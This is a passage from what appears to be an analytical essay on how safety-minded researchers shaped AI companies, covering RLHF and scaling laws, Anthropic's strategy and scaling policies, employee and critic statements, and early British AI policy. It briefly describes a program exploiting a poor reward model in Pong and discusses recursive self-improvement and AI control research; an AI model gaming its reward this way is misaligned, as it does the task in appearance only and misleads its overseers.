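Readers on LessWrong pressed Carlsmith on the shares. One argued that a person who assesses Claude should not stand to lose huge sums if the assessment goes badly. An Anthropic employee replied that they almost never thought about the value of their own shares when they argued for costly measures, and another reader pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them. Carlsmith agreed that the shares created a real conflict of interest. He decided to accept them for now, because of what he could donate and the freedom and security they would give him and his family, but said he might give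 them up later.

He wrote this before starting the job, so it is better evidence of why people join AI companies than of what they achieve there. He hopes that if he came to think the move was a mistake, he would admit it and leave. That will be harder to do with friends at the company and a fortune in its shares. He also thinks Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

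### The employees' statement of July 2026

Nine months later Carlsmith signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement by employees of AI companies. The signers warn that AI may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They say each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing this work. They don't ask anyone to use those tools yet, although Pirate Wires presented the statement as a plea to slow the companies down.

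The statement appeared on 28 July. akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the list from that day has 1,134 signers, and Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, later gave the total as 1,324. The signers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and smaller companies. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reprints a count by company from the first evening, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn. By that count, 546 people at Anthropic had signed (9.8% of its staff), compared with 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google (1.9%).

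Google's share is probably too high, because the staff figure used, about 10,200, appears to cover only DeepMind, while some signers work elsewhere in Google. Anthropic's higher share fits the idea that people worried about AI choose to work there. It could also reflect the example of Dario Amodei, who signed along with several co-founders. Meta AI's chief scientist signed too. As with MATS alumni, the figures don't show how many signers are effective altruists.

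The statement is weak evidence that insiders can restrain their employers. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signing it therefore did not require much defiance, although 267 of the first day's signers withheld their names, which suggests that some still saw a risk.

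Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the statement played down the danger. He said engineers who thought a bridge might well collapse would not begin by praising the better commutes it could bring. Mowshowitz agreed that the opening was too soft but defended the vagueness, because it let people sign despite disagreeing about how great the danger was and whether it was time to act. The statement gave officials a public admission by senior people at several competing companies that none of them felt able to slow down alone, which officials could not easily get from outside critics.

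The government already had some power over the companies. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and that officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of a model. But holding back a finished model doesn't stop a company from using it internally to build the next one, which is the kind of research the signers were worried about.

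Some employees have taken bolder positions. In 2024 thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, asked the companies to stop silencing people who raised concerns about risk, as The Hill reported. In 2026 hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees urged their employers to resist military pressure for looser limits on AI. Both companies were reportedly negotiating for work that Anthropic had refused because of that pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. *Pacing the Frontier* left its signers free to carry on with their work, unlike these letters, which asked employers to give something up. One signer of *Pacing the Frontier*, Geoff Penington of OpenAI, wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now rather wished they were harder to find.

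## Safety research that also made models more useful

Some people who joined AI companies to work on safety ended up improving the products. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed partly because they worried about losing control of AI. OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT. Another case is research on scaling laws, which let companies forecast how much better a larger model would perform.

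### Learning from comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that raise a score, called the reward. This works well in a game with points but badly for a task like cleaning a table, because it is hard to write a formula that rewards only a clean table, and the program may find a way to score highly without doing the job.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the formula with human judgement. Three processes run side by side:

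1. A program acts in a simulated world. A person watches two clips of it, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
2. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score.
3. The first program trains to raise its score from the reward model, which can judge far more clips than a person could watch.

If the reward model gives two clips total scores of r₁ and r₂, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a one-point lead means about 73%. Chess ratings use the same idea to predict who will win a game.

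The team taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, although nobody had written a formula for a backflip. Human feedback was also cheap. For an Atari game, the team estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in wages, compared with $25 for computing. But a program could still exploit a poor reward model. When the team collected comparisons only at the start of training, one program learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

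In their introduction, the researchers justified the work by citing Bostrom's book and other warnings about AI systems whose goals differ from ours, and by arguing that removing the need for a formula would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL". So they expected from the start that a method for controlling AI would make it more useful. They credited earlier researchers with the basic approach and described their main contribution as making it work on much harder tasks.

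### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, after training it to predict the next word of text from the internet. This did not make it good at doing what users asked. When one user asked in French for a story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced a list of more story requests.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out to fix this. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to users' requests, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and a reward model learned their preferences. Finally, the team trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly, and called the result InstructGPT.

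The contractors preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of what the user wanted.

Most of the requests were for writing or brainstorming, where following the user's instructions matters a great deal, so the small model could do better without having more knowledge than the large one. RLHF gave ordinary users access to abilities that GPT-3 already had but that they couldn't easily reach. The final stage of training used less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3 had needed. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was better value than training larger models.

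The gains in safety were mixed. InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising a given text. It gave about 25% fewer toxic responses than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but was much more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be toxic.

The team also wanted a low "alignment tax", meaning that a safer model should lose little of its ability at other tasks. They reasoned that companies might not adopt a method that made their models worse. The aim is sensible for people who want safety methods to be used, but it favours research that companies can profit from.

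OpenAI (2022) said it trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, with small changes to the data. Contractors wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. The underlying model finished its main training in early 2022, and ChatGPT launched that November.

### Did RLHF make chatbots possible to sell?

Critics of the research say it removed the main obstacle to selling chatbots. The New York Times' *The Secret Ingredient of ChatGPT Is Human Advice* compares ChatGPT with Galactica, which Meta had released two weeks earlier and withdrawn after complaints that it made up historical events. Both used the same basic technology, but OpenAI had improved its model with human feedback. The comparison gives the critics some support, though the two companies had built different products from different models.

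Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 project, replied to the critics in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. That would put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. He gave several reasons for having done the work anyway:

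- Most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. They had little interest in what would go wrong with the method until somebody had made it work.
- More ambitious safety proposals need the same parts. In one of them, debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.
- Researchers learn more about a method's dangers by building and testing it than by arguing about it.
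- Holding back RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, and progress might then have come more suddenly.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed the estimate in the comments. He thought ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI and that RLHF deserved at least half the credit. When they compared assumptions, the gap between the two men narrowed:

1. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2–5%.
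2. Christiano found that plausible. He guessed that a lasting increase of this size would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and that the release of ChatGPT as a whole had brought it forward by one to four.
3. Habryka thought this money would do three to five times as much to speed up AGI as the average dollar spent on AI, because more of it would go directly into trying to build AGI. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified competition. His estimate came to 8–16 weeks.

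If RLHF deserves half the credit, Habryka's figure implies that it sped up AGI by one to two months. Both estimates are guesses by well-informed people, one of whom was defending his own work, and neither had a tested model of how investment turns into progress. Even the critic's estimate is far below a year.

They disagreed more about what OpenAI could have done without RLHF. Christiano thought a model trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect, because ChatGPT was free and easy to use and most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. Two versions of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI sold allow a rough test. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people rated highly, and trained text-davinci-003 against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better, but commenters on *Thoughts on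 the impact of RLHF research* pointed out that the two models' training data may also have differed.

Habryka answered with the example of Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine Bing in early 2023, which became notorious for hostile replies. One outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it by imitation alone. If so, imitation was not good enough for a public product, however well it did in ordinary tests, because users who set out to provoke a chatbot can embarrass its owner with a few bad answers. Ouyang and colleagues provide firmer evidence that some alternatives were worse. When they trained GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks written as instructions, the contractors preferred InstructGPT to these versions 78–79% of the time. But the researchers didn't test the alternative Christiano had in mind, a chatbot trained on a large set of good conversations.

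Christiano's defenders also said that others would soon have used RLHF. John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and would probably have tried it or something equally good. Habryka objected that Schulman cared about safety too, and that Anthropic, where many of the same people worked, was the only other company he knew of with its own RLHF system. This makes it harder to say what researchers with no interest in safety would have done. But three of the 2017 paper's six authors worked at DeepMind and the method was public, so Google at least knew how to use it.

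One reader objected that, as with Ana and Ben, this defence discounts the good along with the harm. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters, which is true, but that applies to the harm too. If safety researchers got RLHF a year early, the extra year they had to study its faults also gave companies another year to sell products that used it.

The value of that year depends partly on whether RLHF will help control much stronger systems. Jan Leike, who worked on both papers, told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that he didn't think it would scale. People can't reliably choose the better of two answers if they understand neither. If Leike is right, the main safety benefit has to come from later methods that build on RLHF, although companies have already benefited commercially.

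### Scaling laws

One participant in the same discussion thought RLHF was the wrong thing to criticize. They thought the best argument that safety researchers had done harm was that these researchers had helped train large language models at all.

Dario Amodei has since said that his team at OpenAI made language models larger because the existing ones weren't smart enough for RLHF. Chris Olah, another co-founder of Anthropic, recalled that the scaling work was part of the safety team's programme. The team thought forecasting AI progress would help persuade others to take both that progress and safety seriously.

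Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes, the largest about two million times bigger than the smallest. They measured each model's loss, which is lower when the model is better at predicting the next word of text it hasn't seen. They found that, with enough data and a model of the right size, loss falls with computing power C according to a power law:

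L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

C₀ is a constant estimated from the results. Using ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, an 11% reduction. If a company spends $1 million on training and gets a loss of 3.0, the law predicts a loss of about 2.67 for $10 million and 2.38 for $100 million, assuming the price of computing stays the same.

The returns are poor, since halving the loss would take about a million times the computing power. But investors could now estimate what they would get before they paid for it. The network's design also mattered surprisingly little. A network with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48, so a company could improve its models by buying more chips, without waiting for a new idea.

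Even with the law, investors could not tell from a model's loss which new abilities it would have or whether customers would pay for them. The law is also a pattern in experimental results, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against treating it as a universal theorem.

OpenAI acted on the results quickly. According to Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, they were part of the justification for training GPT-3, and the same team led that effort. Four of the ten authors (Kaplan, McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei) later co-founded Anthropic.

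Others might well have found the scaling law. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) credits a 2017 study by Hestness and colleagues with early evidence that deep learning improves predictably with scale. Kaplan writes in *Human Level AI by 2030?*, slides for a talk, that AI is progressing because progress is "very easy" and comes mostly from greater resources. If he is right, a rival would probably have noticed the law before long.

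Acting on the scaling laws also required somebody to risk a large sum. Google invented the transformer, the kind of network behind GPT-3, but at first chose not to scale up its language models aggressively. The scaling work therefore probably sped up AI more than RLHF did. It helped persuade OpenAI to build GPT-3, which RLHF later made easier to sell. How much time this saved depends on how long Google would have waited, which nobody in the dispute over RLHF tried to estimate.

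### Which of the researchers were EA-aligned

| Work | Authors with documented EA ties | Kind of tie | Other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei | Both advised Open Philanthropy; Amodei had also signed the giving pledge | 4, of whom 3 worked at DeepMind |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan | Amodei as above; Kaplan had an early interest in effective charity | 8 |
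| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Paul Christiano, Amanda Askell | Christiano as above; Askell had been married to William MacAskill | 18 |

Of these researchers, Amodei most clearly shared the beliefs of effective altruism, at least in his earlier years. He was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, according to *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, a post on the EA Forum. Christiano's ties are professional and include a research associate position at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's centre in Oxford (Filan, 2021). Askell's former marriage is weak evidence of her own views, and she has said that effective altruism is not a theme at Anthropic.

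People with documented ties to effective altruism were a minority of each paper's authors, but some had important roles. Christiano led the 2017 work. He was considering simulated feedback, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use feedback from real people. Amodei later guided the research on scaling laws.

The role of EA money is harder to trace. Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI three months before the 2017 paper appeared. Some of the money may have paid for early work on RLHF and scaling, but the grant ended well before InstructGPT.

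### Does safety research still have a double use?

AI companies have continued to publish a lot of safety research that can also improve their products. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They classified 39% as work on improving human feedback and 24% as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Only one paper was about deliberately building misaligned models to study them, and none was about controlling a model that its developers don't trust.

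If companies preferred profitable safety research, one would expect this pattern. But some work on human feedback addresses the problem Leike raised of judging answers that people can't understand. A count of papers also doesn't show how much any of them sped up a product's development, and companies may keep their most profitable safety research secret.

*What just happened?*, an essay on the history of alignment research, argues that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. It also argues that this helped the three leading companies pursue AGI in the name of safety.

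*Safetywashing* (2024) tests part of this claim. It compares dozens of models and finds that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general ability and with the computing power used in training. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. The finding is evidence about what the benchmarks measure, but it doesn't show that safety research makes models more capable, since the effect of capability on safety scores could explain the whole correlation.

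Forecasting research raises the same worry as the scaling laws did. In a 2025 *Expert Survey* on research priorities, one respondent feared that predicting new AI abilities could help people develop them, which might cancel out the safety benefit. The EA donors Open Philanthropy and Tallinn still fund Epoch AI, a research institute that makes such forecasts.

Much of the recent writing on dual use is about misuse, which is a separate problem from speed because people can use alignment methods to do harm without bringing AGI any closer. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that techniques for controlling an AI system precisely could also help a malicious owner, and proposes that alignment papers include a short assessment of this risk. *Position* (2026) warns that governments could use alignment methods for censorship, but opposes stopping the research because badly aligned systems are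 dangerous too.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) addresses speed directly, with a mathematical model in which some of the money spent on safety leaks into making AI more capable. In the model, a fund can tolerate more leakage if dangerous AI is far off, and less if much safety work remains. The paper proposes a fund that would pay only for projects whose results are weakly correlated with general capabilities.

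This rule would be hard to apply early enough. The fund might have turned down InstructGPT, which OpenAI was already testing on its customers' requests. But in 2017, when RLHF experiments involved backflips and Atari games, the fund would have had little reason to expect that the method would help sell chatbots.

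## Whether Anthropic made its rivals go faster or take more care

Anthropic's founders started the company because they feared what careless companies might do with AI, and they expected its example to make rivals more careful. Critics say it mainly increased the competition those rivals faced.

### What Anthropic said it would do

Anthropic explained its strategy in its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*. The company argued that safety researchers need frontier models, because the most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. It added that if large models turned out to be very dangerous, somebody would need one to convince the rest of the world of the danger.

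Anthropic admitted that this plan could backfire. It had to avoid speeding up the release of dangerous technology, but if it was too cautious, the most careful researchers would only study systems far behind the frontier. As a compromise, it did not publish most of its capabilities research and tried to be careful about demonstrating what its models could do.

Some people who talked to Dario Amodei in the early years expected Anthropic to show more restraint. The essayist Gwern Branwen recalled on LessWrong in March 2024 that a conversation in October 2022 had left the clear impression that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only second-best ones. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, also understood that the company had committed not to advance the frontier meaningfully with a launch. Neither man produced a written promise, and Anthropic's published strategy didn't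 contain one.

Anthropic told investors something different. In April 2023, a month after the essay, TechCrunch reported on a leaked presentation in which the company said that those with the best models of 2025–26 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. According to Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Anthropic also offered investors a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching". A company that expects the leaders to become impossible to catch has a strong reason to race, even if it sincerely worries about the result.

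Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that rivals can adopt safety methods Anthropic publishes, and may copy responsible practices that help it hire good people. When a recruit says one of these practices attracted them to Anthropic, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

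This is a plausible way for one company to influence another, but the evidence for it is Amodei's own account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but notes that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices even if they don't care about them, which may give rivals a false impression of what attracts talent.

The 2023 essay said little about how rivals would react. In *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the essay, Matuschak asked why other laboratories would take any notice of the company's safety work. He also complained that the company had not discussed the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, all of whom would have strong reasons to speed up.

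### The launch of ChatGPT

The best evidence that Anthropic hurried a rival involves the first version of Claude. Anthropic trained it in the spring of 2022 but decided not to release it, keeping it for safety research.

In autumn 2022, while OpenAI was preparing GPT-4, its leaders heard that Anthropic was developing a chatbot, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023. According to three people who worked at OpenAI, its leaders told staff in November 2022 to launch a chatbot within weeks. The staff were to put a chat interface on GPT-3.5, which the company already had. Some employees were uneasy about the rush. Hao tells the same story in her 2025 book, *Empire of AI*.

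The three sources are anonymous, but they agree that OpenAI's leaders ordered the launch. The reason is less certain. The leaders also told staff that a chatbot would show how people used such a system, which would help with GPT-4, so they may have wanted both the data and a head start.

GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. If OpenAI would otherwise have waited and launched its first chatbot with GPT-4, the rumour about Anthropic brought the launch forward by about fifteen weeks. It didn't make the underlying model any more capable, because OpenAI had finished training it months before. Any effect on later models had to come through the money and competition that followed, and there was plenty of both. The New York Times reported that Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's launch.

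Christiano's and Habryka's estimates of how far ChatGPT brought AGI forward ranged from one to 16 weeks. Anthropic could be responsible for only part of that, since OpenAI or someone else would soon have released a popular chatbot anyway.

The episode also shows a problem with holding a product back quietly. OpenAI had heard that a competing chatbot existed but could not see that Anthropic was holding it back for research, so it had to guess when Claude would appear. Anthropic lost the chance to launch first and still caused some of the hurry it had hoped to avoid. If Anthropic had publicly promised not to release Claude before a certain date, OpenAI might have been reassured, or it might have learned exactly how long it had to get ahead.

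### From second-best to the front

Anthropic began releasing Claude in early 2023, after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A year later it launched Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than GPT-4 on most standard tests. People who remembered the early conversations thought Anthropic had broken a promise. But GPT-4 was a year old by then, and OpenAI probably learned little about what was possible from a slightly better score.

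Amodei said in October 2026 that Anthropic had held a lead of several months with its Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. He says a leading company can do more to raise other companies' safety standards, but he concedes the critics' main point that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He doesn't estimate how much faster the field moves as a result.

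The newest worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic warns about this in public while presenting it to investors as an advantage, and offers three pieces of evidence:

- In its stock-market filing, Anthropic disclosed that Claude writes over 90% of its own code.
- The company also wrote there that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration by AI.
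- METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found evidence that this work had sped up AI development by a factor of nearly two.

Nathan Calvin, the critic whom Amodei answered in October, added that Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks and that the company uses huge amounts of computing power to speed up its own research. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replied that these were ordinary business decisions made before he called for the industry to slow down.

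All this is good evidence that Anthropic is racing, but weaker evidence about how Anthropic affects its rivals, since they also have models that write code and would use them whether or not Anthropic existed. To show that Anthropic sped up its rivals, critics would need more accounts like the one about ChatGPT, in which people inside a rival company explain why it made a decision.

### Responsible scaling policies

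The strongest evidence for Anthropic's good influence is a document. In September 2023 the company published the first responsible scaling policy, a rule tying further AI development or release to safety measures. It worked roughly like this:

1. Anthropic tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon.
2. Each level of danger requires a set of safeguards, on the pattern of the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.
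3. If a model reaches a level before the safeguards are ready, Anthropic holds back its release or stops training more powerful models until they are.

OpenAI published its own version, the Preparedness Framework, that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. In the same month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish policies of this kind. California law has required large developers to have them since January 2026. Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in the law, SB 53, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

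The order of events is consistent with rivals copying Anthropic, but they had other reasons to act. The British government had asked the leading companies for their safety policies before its November 2023 summit. Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, whose testing team became METR, had also worked on the idea of such policies and recommended them to AI developers in general. Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy, so effective altruists may deserve some credit for the policies even if Anthropic's example made little difference.

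Competition could also loosen the policies. In April 2025 OpenAI added to its policy that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while careless ones continued. In the new version, Anthropic kept a stronger promise for times when it is clearly in the lead, and otherwise aimed at least to match its rivals' safeguards.

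The argument for the change is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it adopted the commitments. A promise to pause matters most when rivals are close behind, because that is when a company has the most to lose by stopping. Anthropic removed the promise for just those conditions. This meets the earlier definition of racing, because Anthropic took less care than it had promised out of fear that others would get ahead.

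Amodei defends the new policy as necessary for flexibility. Calvin also objects to a second document, a "frontier compliance framework", which he says has no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally. Those rules would matter a great deal for self-improvement, because a model can help build its successor without going on sale.

### What Anthropic has held back

| What Anthropic delayed | How long | Meanwhile |
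|---|---|---|
| Release of the first Claude | Spring 2022 to early 2023 | Anthropic used it for safety research |
| General release of Mythos-class models | February to June 2026 | A small group of partners used them for cyber defence |
| Pretraining of its next model | November 2026 to January 2027, at least six weeks | Anthropic works on security and alignment |

Anthropic waited to release the Mythos models widely until it had stronger safeguards against hacking. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* sympathizes with cynics who see Anthropic's warnings about its models as marketing. In their view, the company called Mythos Preview too dangerous for the public, then released a version with guardrails, called Fable, two months later.

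The cynics' theory doesn't explain why a company would give up months of sales when it could have issued the warning and released the model with weaker safeguards. But a company that announces a dangerous new ability also tells its rivals that they can achieve it. By October, according to Anthropic, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The delay gave people who defend computer systems a few months to prepare, but it could only briefly keep the ability from others.

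With both Claude and Mythos, Anthropic delayed a product it had already built. The pause that Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 instead delays pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns from an enormous body of data. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. No security incident prompted the decision, and Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

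The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. A commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* thought other steps deserved more attention, including moving many researchers from capabilities to safety.

Whether a delay at one company slows down the world depends on how far ahead the company is. If Anthropic is ahead and delays a new capability, and nobody else changes their plans, the world gets that capability later by the length of the delay or the length of Anthropic's lead over its closest rival, whichever is shorter. A six-week delay at Anthropic would delay the world by six weeks if its lead was three months, by four weeks if its lead was four weeks, and not at all if it was behind.

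Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That closeness also limits what the delay can achieve unless the other companies delay too. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction, but too small. He thinks getting the risk very low would require many years of slower progress. That is far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably take an international agreement.

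### The statement of 18 November

Critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement* a day before Anthropic's shares began trading and twelve days before Amodei announced the delay. The statement, organised by Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while the company "races to build it first", and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

The signers disagree about much else. They include Nate Soares, who fears that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible. Émile Torres, who blames effective altruism for much of the race, also signed, as did the psychologist Steven Pinker and several winners of the Nobel Prize and the Fields Medal.

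Such a list shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but it can't show that the company sped anything up, and few of the signers have seen the inside of an AI company. The organisers' specific charges are more useful. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists three: that Anthropic sells self-improvement to investors as an advantage, that it weakened its scaling policy, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills.

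Anthropic did change its scaling policy. The signers say it "quietly" weakened its pledges, but that is unfair about the February change, which CNN reported at the time. The company's lobbying record is mixed. The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic refused to back a California safety bill in 2024 until lawmakers removed key provisions, but a year later the company supported SB 53, when Amodei says doing so was politically dangerous.

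The statement singles out Anthropic because Anthropic presents itself as a safety company, and doesn't say that the company's rivals are safer. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, goes further and calls Anthropic the "most guilty" of the companies pursuing self-improvement. Jaan Tallinn, who helped found and fund the institute, also led Anthropic's first funding round.

The next day, Soares made a moral argument in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He says he is unsure whether it is right to build a technology that threatens everyone because you think you would do it more safely than your competitors. But he is confident that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. By this standard, it is not enough for a company to behave better than its rivals. Amodei could point to his proposals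 for legislation, which include a legal speed limit on self-improvement. But he still calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

### A critic's case for and against the strategy

The most detailed recent criticism appeared on LessWrong on 29 November. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, infers the company's real plan from its behaviour:

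1. Race as fast as possible to the most capable AI that Anthropic thinks it can control.
2. Pause there, and spend the lead over its rivals on alignment research.
3. Resume, let AI improve itself very rapidly, and gamble on a "pivotal act", a decisive step that would end the danger from everyone else's AI.

Anthropic has never published such a plan. A day later Amodei denied something close to the first step, writing that his strategy was not to rush to finish safe AI before someone else finished unsafe AI. The denial is hard to test because a company following either strategy would try to stay in front, publish safety research and sometimes hold a model back. The strategies would differ most in how the company used a long lead, which Anthropic hasn't had.

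CA23 thinks the plan is deeply flawed but grants it six defences:

- Lasting safety from AI is very hard to achieve, and few people have a complete plan for it.
- If there is almost no risk of AI pursuing the wrong goals, the plan might be the best available.
- People today are not especially moral, which could be a reason to let Anthropic gain power.
- Anthropic's models have fewer ordinary faults of behaviour than OpenAI's.
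- Commercial success gives a company influence over policy.
- Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

The last of these matters most here, because it comes from an opponent and concerns what rivals would otherwise have done. It is still a judgement, as CA23's "probably" suggests. The point about influence can also count against Anthropic, since a company can use its standing to argue for weaker laws as well as stronger ones. The point about morality would alarm many signatories of the November statement, whose main objection is to Anthropic gaining power in the name of the greater good.

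CA23 first objects that Anthropic will have a lead of less than a month when the time comes to pause. A month is very little time to solve a problem that researchers have worked on for years, even if AI does much of the research. Amodei's estimate of a few months is longer, but that is the most that usually separates the American companies, and Anthropic isn't always in front.

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one to superintelligence and one to better safety practices. This may be worthwhile if the practices are good enough to prevent a disaster. He thinks that even Anthropic's are "woefully inadequate". If he is right, the world will get dangerous AI sooner and won't be ready for it. Amodei believes that careful work can make the risks very small. They disagree mostly about how hard alignment is, so evidence about when products were launched won't settle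 the question.

They disagree less about whether Anthropic needs to lead. After the White House published an accord on superintelligence this autumn, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei has since accepted that the company could have handled the matter better, and writes in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't ahead. If so, Anthropic could fall back a little, put less pressure on its rivals and keep much of its good influence.

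The delay to January is a small test of this. OpenAI and Google could respond by putting off some of their own training or use the six weeks to catch up.

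## Advisers and officials in the British government

A government can hold every AI developer to the same limits, which no company can do alone. It can also help developers build faster. Britain took up the dangers of advanced AI earlier and more publicly than most countries, and some of its advisers came from EA-aligned organisations. It now has a respected public body that tests AI models and a plan for more data centres, but no law that binds frontier AI companies.

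### From white paper to summit

On 29 March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set out its plans for AI in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The plan left existing regulators to write rules for their own industries. It included existential risk from AGI as an example of the "high impact but low probability" dangers that a central team would monitor. The response from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Jaan Tallinn co-founded, quoted a researcher who called this inclusion encouraging.

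The government's tone then changed quickly:

- In April it promised £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT.
- On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Downing Street's account of the meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks they discussed.
- On 30 May hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
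- In June Sunak announced a global summit on AI safety and chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce.
- On 26 October he promised what he called the world's first AI safety institute. The summit opened six days later at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre.

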